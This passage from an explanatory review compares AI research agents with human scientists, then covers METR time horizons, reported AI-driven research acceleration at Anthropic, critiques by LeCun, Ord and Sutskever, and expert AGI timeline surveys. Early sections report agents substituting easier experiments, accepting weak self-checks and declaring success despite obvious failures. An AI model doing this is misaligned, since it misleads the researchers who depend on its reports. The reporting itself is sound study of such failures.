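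The agents also committed too early. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model-usage budget unspent. Their automated reviewers repeatedly judged the papers not good enough, often for the same reasons the human experts gave later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better experiment. This resembles the plateau that Raileanu described in research agents.

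One reviewer gave the paper on personas 3 out of 4 for originality. Researchers already knew that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others. The agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers did not have this effect, which the reviewer thought potentially interesting.

But two papers are a very small sample, and both reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers were also co-authors of the study, and people who have spent months on one approach may undervalue a different one. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this to matter, and have released one of them so other experts can judge it. The team also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

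*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports similar behaviour across a larger set of research problems. In the records of 64 attempts by nine agents, the agents often accepted weak checks of their own work, replaced the required experiments with easier ones, and continued with methods they knew to be inadequate. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a cruder version of the problem in earlier models. In a test with four research ideas, three of which failed, agents declared success despite obvious failures. Opus 4.8 reported its disappointing results more honestly, but then treated them as discoveries.

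### A society of agents

*A Society of AI Scientists* reports the largest comparison so far. Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors posted the preprint on 19 November 2026 (listed in Torres, 2026, *No. 036*), and it has not been peer reviewed. In the study, 936 agents worked for 12 weeks on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints, and produced 936 studies.

In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), people in 35 laboratories chose the research topics and set the budgets, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models, chose their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and criticised one another's work in chat rooms. Most agents studied small open language models, so other agents could check the results by rerunning the code.

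The preprint then compared 202 of the studies with recent preprints by people. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, two AI judges scored the papers out of 10. The judges did not know which were which. The agents' studies averaged higher for experimental rigour (9.02 to 7.00) and for keeping claims in line with the evidence (9.32 to 7.23). The human papers averaged higher for novelty (7.45 to 7.05) and significance (7.34 to 7.04).

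Those leads are small, but the gap was much larger on another measure. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, while only 20% of the agents' studies did. The agents covered a similar range of topics, but left to themselves they tended to make small changes to existing tests. This fits Wolf's complaint that models fill in gaps between things people already know.

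The two measures can be reconciled if AI judges are bad at scoring novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models reviewing papers give more weight to technical validity and less to novelty than experts do. In 2024, Si and colleagues tested five automated judges, and none agreed with the human reviewers as well as the reviewers agreed with one another. Newer models may be better judges, but the true difference in novelty could still be much larger than the 0.4 difference in their scores. The figures of 89% and 20% also depend on who sorted the papers and what they counted as genuinely new, which Times Higher Education does not report.

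The high marks for rigour also need some caution, because a paper can describe a careful experiment that contains a bug. When agents' serious criticisms were tested by rerunning code and checking data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases, according to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report. Somebody had already raised an objection in these cases, so the figure can't be applied to all the studies. Still, it means that reading a manuscript was a poor way to find out whether its conclusion was right. Soha adds that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and that nobody has fully verified their accounts.

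The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage in one way. Each agent typically led a single study and published it, whereas a person who gets a dull result may drop the project and never post a preprint. Nobody knows how much of the gap in novelty this explains, but a fairer test would compare the agents' best studies with the human papers, or include projects that people abandoned.

Even at 20%, the agents would have produced nearly 190 studies with something genuinely new in three months, if that rate holds for all 936. But people would have to find them among about 750 others, and then work out which of the new things mattered.

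### Why the results differ

| Study | Time people had | What the machines entered | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 12 minutes per problem | Nearly every idea | People | Machines far ahead |
| Si and colleagues, proposals | 5.5 hours on average | Best few of about 200 ideas per topic | Experts | Machines ahead on novelty |
| Si and colleagues, finished projects | 5.5 hours, then about 100 for another researcher to test the idea | The same kind of proposal | Experts | No clear winner |
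| 936 agents | A full research project | Usually one study per agent | AI models | Machines ahead on rigour, people on novelty |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Months | One paper per question | Authors of the human papers | Machines rejected |

The type of task probably explains most of the disagreement. Machines did best when people had little time and nobody had to carry out the idea. A language model can combine distantly related pieces of knowledge in seconds, and a person can't do much more than that in 12 minutes. Given months, a researcher can run an experiment, see that the question was badly posed and ask a better one. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had enough time and money to do this at least once but did not.

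These studies also compared machines with very different people. Beating a team of students at a problem they had just seen is like passing the median adult on one of Burnell's ten faculties, while beating the researchers who wrote a strong conference paper at their own question is closer to surpassing the best specialist. Someone could therefore accept every result in the table and say that machines are already more creative than most people but not yet better researchers than the experts.

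Different judges can rate the same work differently. *ScientistTwo* (2026) presents a research system as expert-level partly because an automated judge, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, accepted 72% of its papers. Kirgis and colleagues found this judge the most lenient of those they tried, and report that it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. It does reject some work, since none of the rival systems in *ScientistTwo* passed. But if a judge sometimes passes very poor papers, its approval is weak evidence of expert-level work.

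In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents chose their own questions and wrote five complete papers without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. Like the human experts in the other studies, they identified choosing a worthwhile question as the weak point.

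The older models had the better results, so improvements in the models cannot explain the pattern. Si and colleagues used a model from 2024, and the creativity study used models mostly from early 2025. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran on much more capable models from 2026 and did worse, which must be because they faced a harder task and stricter judges. A trend over time therefore can't be inferred from these comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 might write far better proposals than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and its proposals might also hold up better when carried out, but none of these studies gave both models the same test. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5.

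## Measured capability across domains and where the trends lead

None of the blind comparisons gave an old model and a new one the same test. Benchmarks make that possible because each is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring. But the tasks have to be easy to score, and Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which means that the best models score too close to full marks for the test to distinguish them. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how long a task a model can finish, and AI companies to publish how often their agents succeed at real work.

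### Good at olympiads, bad at counting

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and models have since solved problems that no person had. In February 2026 the same systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space, or recover from a basic mistake partway through a long task. Researchers call capability uneven or "jagged" when one system exceeds experts at some tasks but fails at others that people find easy.

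The pattern also appears within a single profession. OpenAI estimated that its agents, working without help on the company's own research, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives estimates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of these jobs may take longer than others, which would explain part of the gap.

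*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, added to its tests in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Experts can judge anybody's proposals harshly, so a fairer test of the models' designs would mix them with designs by outside researchers and not tell the judges which were which.

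| Work | Result | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | Gold-medal standard (2025) | About the top twelfth of contestants |
| Self-contained software tasks | 50% success on tasks of about 16 hours (spring 2026) | Time that skilled professionals needed |
| OpenAI's research, tasks of two to four hours | 46% success without help (October 2026) | Estimated time for a person |
| OpenAI's research, tasks of four to eight hours | 35% success without help (October 2026) | Estimated time for a person |
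| Designing tests of AI | No useful designs (November 2026) | Judgement of METR's staff |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Below people (November 2026) | People who did the same task |
| Learning a physical skill | Huge amounts of practice in simulation (2025) | About ten hours for a teenager learning to drive |

Much of the unevenness in AI capability across domains comes from training, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Ilya Sutskever thinks robots can become dexterous through simulated practice but are nowhere near learning a new skill in the real world as fast as a person does.

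### Ten domains at once

The claim that AI will surpass humans in every domain is false if there is even one domain where it doesn't. Suppose someone divides human work into ten domains and gives AI a 90% chance of surpassing humans in each by some date. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that AI surpasses humans in all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they are fully correlated, so that AI surpasses humans in all ten or in none, the chance is 90%. Someone who thinks the outcomes are independent and wants to be 90% confident about all ten has to be about 99% confident about each.

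The truth is probably between these extremes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone invents a general method for learning any skill, which would let AI surpass humans in all ten domains, and that if nobody does, each domain independently has a 50% chance. Each domain then has a 90% chance overall (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), while the chance for all ten is slightly above 80%, almost all of it from the general method. If developers instead have to build new training tasks for every domain, the outcomes are closer to independent. The current unevenness across domains suggests that much of the progress so far has come this way.

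The number of domains matters too. If AI had a 90% chance of surpassing humans in each of a hundred independent domains, its chance of surpassing them in all hundred would be below one in 30,000. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do "every task", so a forecaster who expects it soon is presumably counting on progress that carries across domains.

### Measuring difficulty in hours

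The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.
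2. An agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task for people.

If T is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^β)

Here H is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when T equals H. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

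A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, and agents are usually several times faster at tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the rate varies between tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, because the problems could be divided among a thousand people.

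METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated the best models' horizon at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019.

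### Ten months or twenty-two

If growth stays exponential, the horizon after t days is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon today and d is the doubling time. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, when the top of its measurable range was about 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings. That takes roughly 10 months at 89 days per doubling and 22 months at 196. Counting from spring 2026, models would reach month-long tasks in early 2027 or early 2028. Both rates come from METR's own data, and the year between them depends only on whether the recent trend or the long one continues.

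The starting point is also uncertain. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, because few were long enough for the best models to fail. A model that passes nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. The longer tasks METR added in November should help, but many of their durations are estimates.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam puts Mythos Preview's time horizon at about four hours for 80% success. Combined with 16 hours at 50%, this implies β = 1, which puts the horizon at under two hours for 90% success and about ten minutes for 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. It expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, but they would start much lower.

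The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, and that difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the acceleration since 2024 may come from the scale.

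METR gives further reasons for caution in applying long time horizons to jobs. Its tasks are self-contained, with results that software can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. The human completion times also come from contractors new to the project. An employee who knows the code may work far faster, so a 16-hour horizon may cover less than two days of that employee's work.

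METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other domains, such as self-driving and computer use, using less reliable data. The horizons followed similar exponential trends but differed greatly in length, and METR expects those for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. AI might therefore have a month-long horizon in software but one of hours or minutes in other domains.

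### How long the tasks are at work

Naam compared such projections with internal records from two AI companies. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark scores, converted into METR horizons, implied tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

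His conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their completion rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. The horizons below come from a rough fit of METR's curve to these figures, treating the two groups as tasks of just under three and just under six hours.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
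|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Two points are too few for a precise curve, but the fit suggests that Naam and his opponents are both partly right. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which lies between METR's two rates. The 80% horizon barely changed. Agents seem to have learned to do many longer tasks while still failing at a fair number of short ones, perhaps because of unclear instructions or missing context.

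Which horizon matters depends on how serious a failure would be. A programmer who can test an agent's code in a minute may be happy with a 50% success rate, because a failed attempt does little harm, while a hospital would want far better than 80% from a surgeon. Progress at 50% is therefore more informative about AI research and software than about medicine or aviation.

Agents are also expensive when researchers use them heavily. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000. These researchers clearly value the agents. When asked what they would trade to keep them for three months, they gave median answers of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But an agent that costs $23,000 a day would be too expensive to count towards HLMI in most occupations.

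### AI that speeds up AI research

Extrapolation assumes that progress continues at a steady exponential rate. The feedback argument gives a reason to expect faster progress, because each generation of AI helps people build the next one sooner. This argument applies I. J. Good's 1965 reasoning to existing companies.

The strongest outside evidence comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measurement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025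 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed, with great uncertainty, about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate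 the change. Its figure could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Both findings can be true, because companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. AI's own contribution to the acceleration is therefore less certain than the doubling.

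The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much higher number from Anthropic's employees, who said in informal polls and interviews that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, the company could be moving less than twice as fast. Suppose half of a project's time goes on work that AI speeds up 12-fold, and the other half doesn't change. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its former time, which makes it about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the project would only be twice as fast. To go further, AI has to take over the remaining work, and if that is mainly judgement, it is the work METR's models did worst at.

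Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude "leads". In September 2026 it estimated the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But people supervised the work Claude led, and METR's interviewees said AI still speeds up research mainly as an assistant.

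### When acceleration sustains itself

A company can double its research speed without being in a feedback loop. For example, a better programming tool might double the speed once, with no further increase. For research to keep accelerating, the gains from each step have to more than offset the growing difficulty of the next.

Suppose, as a simple model, that each step of progress makes researchers g times as fast, but the next step needs h times as much work. Each step then takes h/g times as long as the one before, so progress sustains its own acceleration only if g is greater than h. If g is 1.5 and h is 1.2, every step takes 80% as long as the last. If the first step took one year, any number of steps would take less than five years in total, though shortages of chips, power or data would presumably limit progress well before it became infinitely fast. If h is 1.8 instead, every step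 takes 20% longer than the last, and progress slows down even though AI helps more each time.

A single doubling at one company does not show which case applies. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Several more years of data would distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump, but if g is much larger than h, that evidence would arrive at about the same time as the systems it would help predict.

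The most influential model of this feedback comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The model extrapolates time horizons to the point where AI can take over the coding in AI research, then factors in the resulting speedup and estimates how quickly AI's research judgement improves. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as relying on METR's data because it is "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Weaknesses in the time-horizon measure therefore affect the model too.

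After METR's report on Anthropic, the group moved its dates earlier. It thinks an AI that can fully automate AI research and development is more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the probability somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. According to Mother Jones, Kokotajlo now writes that the intelligence explosion will apparently happen "in 2027 after all".

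The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has had mixed results so far. Mowshowitz thinks the doubling of pace at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario. Naam points out that in the scenario, AI could complete months-long software tasks by about now, and calculates that it overestimates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. Closing a hundredfold gap would take about seven doublings, or 20 months if real tasks began doubling every 89 days, as in METR's faster trend, and the scenario's task lengths stayed fixed. At 80% success, real tasks have lengthened much more slowly than that.

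### LeCun on language models

Other researchers expect present methods to fall short, whatever the recent trend. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments concerns errors. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

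(1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer is almost never correct.

The formula is right, but it assumes that models cannot recover from mistakes. An agent that runs its code and sees a test fail can fix the mistake. The growth of time horizons is strong evidence that models now do this often, since a task of many hours takes far more than 10,000 tokens. The problem LeCun identified has shrunk, but Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors as a weakness in February 2026.

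LeCun also argues that models trained on text lack the visual information from which children learn how objects fall, break and fit together. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of information through the eyes. The text used to train a large language model contains about as much, and would take a person more than a hundred thousand years to read. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world in abstract terms, without predicting every detail, and use those predictions to plan.

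Counting bytes makes the difference look clearer than it is, because most of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next. Developers now also train their models on images and video. The argument is most convincing for physical work, such as running a restaurant kitchen, and least convincing for mathematics, where models have done extremely well with little or no experience of the physical world. It may therefore show that language models will not surpass people in every domain, without ruling out that they will surpass people at most desk work.

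### Ord on the price of the next step

A second objection is that the trend is real but may become too expensive to sustain. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and links the change to reinforcement learning. Companies could increase that kind of training quickly because they started with little of it. A tenfold increase raises the total training budget by 9% when reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of it, but makes the budget 5.5 times as large when it accounts for half.

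The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar case in 2025. He also argued that reinforcement learning uses computing power inefficiently, because a model may work on a problem for a very long time and learn only whether its final answer was right. As tasks get longer, each lesson takes more computing power. Sutskever agrees that such training yields relatively little learning per attempt, and suggests that developers could improve it with a value function, which estimates partway through how well the attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game.

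*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. As of December 2026, METR's results on checkable tasks show no slowdown, and Anthropic's models have improved faster than before. This is evidence against an early slowdown but not against Ord's reasoning, because a company can keep up the pace for a while by spending much more. Better methods, which AI-assisted research is partly meant to find, could also get more out of each unit of computing power. A slower trend would not necessarily make AGI distant, since *METR Time Horizons* expects a slowdown and still puts the median time to AGI at three years.

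### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever raised a more fundamental objection in a late 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn from one problem transfers poorly to the next. He described a model that might do superbly on difficult programming tests, yet introduce a second bug while fixing the first. When the user points this out, the model apologises and then brings back the first bug.

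Sutskever explained the contrast with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. Developers also draw on benchmarks when they choose what to train on, so a model can excel at tests without becoming correspondingly useful.

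One explanation for why people learn from less data than models is that evolution gave them a head start. LeCun has pointed out that teenagers learn to drive with about ten hours of practice, but they bring eyes and a sense of movement that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement. It is much weaker for mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, yet people still learn them from much less data than models need. He concludes that people may have a better learning method.

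Current methods will therefore "go some distance and then peter out", he said, and another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. He is confident that a better method exists because people are proof that it can be done, though he acknowledged that neurons may do more computing than researchers think. He said he had ideas about the method but could not discuss them. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion to pursue a different technical approach from those of its competitors, so he has a commercial interest in the view that their approaches will stall.

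The results of 2026 weaken the objection but don't answer it. Models solved famous problems in mathematics and helped to double the pace of research at Anthropic, which is more than many people would have expected from a method that generalises poorly. But most of these successes came in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate endless practice problems, and the models METR tested were weaker in areas where developers could not. A developer with enough money might get past poor generalisation by training models separately on every valuable skill, but this would be a slow way to reach every domain and would not help with tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

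Sutskever expects that in 5 to 20 years there will be a system that can learn as well as a person and so become superhuman. He compares it to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first but goes out and learns programming or medicine on the job. By his account, the system would count as superintelligent before it could do any of those jobs, but it would not meet the definition of HLMI until it had learned all of them. Copies could learn different jobs at the same time, and Patel suggested that they might then pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. If that worked, the ten domains would no longer be close to independent.

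## When experts and forecasters expect it

Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years was a judgement, not a calculation from a trend. AI Impacts has collected thousands of similar judgements from AI researchers since 2016, and forecasting panels, websites and individual researchers have published others. The dates range from 2027 to 2098, partly because the forecasts are not all about the same thing.

### Four rounds of one survey

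In four survey rounds with almost identical questions, AI Impacts has asked people who have published at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do every task (HLMI), or every occupation (full automation of labour), better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates below are the years in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Survey | Researchers | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labour |
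|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The date researchers give for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier all three times it has changed. A steady drift like this suggests that they react too slowly to new evidence, because if they could tell that their next answer would be earlier, they should give that answer now. But three moves in the same direction are only weak evidence, since they would happen by chance one time in four.

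For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024, according to Portfolio (2026). It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, more than 18 months after the respondents answered, so their answers don't take that year's mathematical proofs into account.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that its 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that it pays respondents so that people without strong opinions will also take part. However, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. A complete set of answers might therefore have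 given a slightly earlier date. The survey also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who know most about unreleased systems, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and says that people should treat them as rough estimates.

### From answers to a curve

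Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half start from the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half start from fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimate the probability of success within each.

Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. Write Fᵢ(t) for the resulting probability that respondent i gives to success within t years. The combined forecast for N respondents is the average at each date:

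F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The headline date is the year in which the average probability, F(t), reaches 50%, and it may not match any individual researcher's estimate. Suppose four researchers out of ten think machines will never do every job, while the other six think they will. The average reaches 50% only when the six put the probability at about 83%, so the headline date falls long after the year a typical believer would name. If six of the ten were sceptics, the average would never reach 50%.

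Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed answers from the 2023 survey and found that opinion about occupations was extremely polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near one.

The medians are easier to interpret than the means because a few people entered enormous numbers. Those numbers hardly affect the medians, but they raised the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation to about 784,000 years.

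| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. People asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have an even chance of arriving said within 20 years, while people asked how likely it was within 20 years said 30%. After curve fitting and averaging, Grace and colleagues get 17 years from the first form of the question and 34 from the second. They weight both equally because they do not know which is more accurate.

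Adamczewski analyzed the same data differently. He used curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points, which a gamma distribution often can't do, though this hardly changed the result. He also took the median probability at each date instead of the mean, and combined the questions about tasks and occupations into one. His curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The published 50% date for HLMI from that round was 2047, so the choice of analysis can shift the date by 26 years.

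He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and he advises against quoting any single year. He estimates that the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%, and this range is more useful than a single year.

### Every task but not every job

Since a job consists of tasks, full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, but the 2024 respondents put it 56 years later.

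AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, and in 2023 it received 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, so most respondents never had to reconcile the two dates. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the occupations question went to more pessimistic people. Something in the questions must have produced the gap, and Grace and colleagues offer several guesses.

Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Those asked about occupations may have allowed for a world war or a ban on AI. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the curve for tasks reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, while the curve for occupations reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110. If disruption had a 37.5% chance of preventing automation for good, the 80% for tasks in 2110 would fall to 0.8 × 0.625 = 50%, which matches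 the answer for occupations. But under the same assumption, the chance of full automation would reach 20% well before 2047, whereas the curve for occupations reaches it in 2051. Permanent disruption therefore cannot explain the whole gap, even if people thought it very likely.

Another guess is that respondents may have given a late date for full automation because they had a hard case in mind. Before that question, they had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The HLMI question's phrase "every task" brings no hard case to mind, although Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that it sets a very high bar and covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. If this explanation is right, the date for HLMI is too early because respondents did not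 take the word "every" seriously.

Respondents may have chosen the hard cases badly, though. Among the jobs they expected to be automated last, the largest group, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical occupations. They seem to have judged their own line of work the hardest to automate, but AI has since improved fastest there.

Respondents may also have pictured physical work when asked about jobs, or ignored the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Someone who imagines hospitals replacing their surgeons will allow time for regulation, building robot factories and overcoming patients' reluctance, all of which the question excludes. If respondents did this, their date for the automation of all occupations is too late.

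Which date to trust depends on which of these explanations is right, and a survey could test them. AI Impacts could ask some people about HLMI after asking about the same four occupations, and give others the assumption about disruption just before the question on full automation. Until someone tries this, there is no good reason to quote 2042 without 2098. Adamczewski found that people had reported the HLMI date from 2023 far more widely than the one for full automation.

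### A panel that forecasts itself

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people chosen for their unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

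The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

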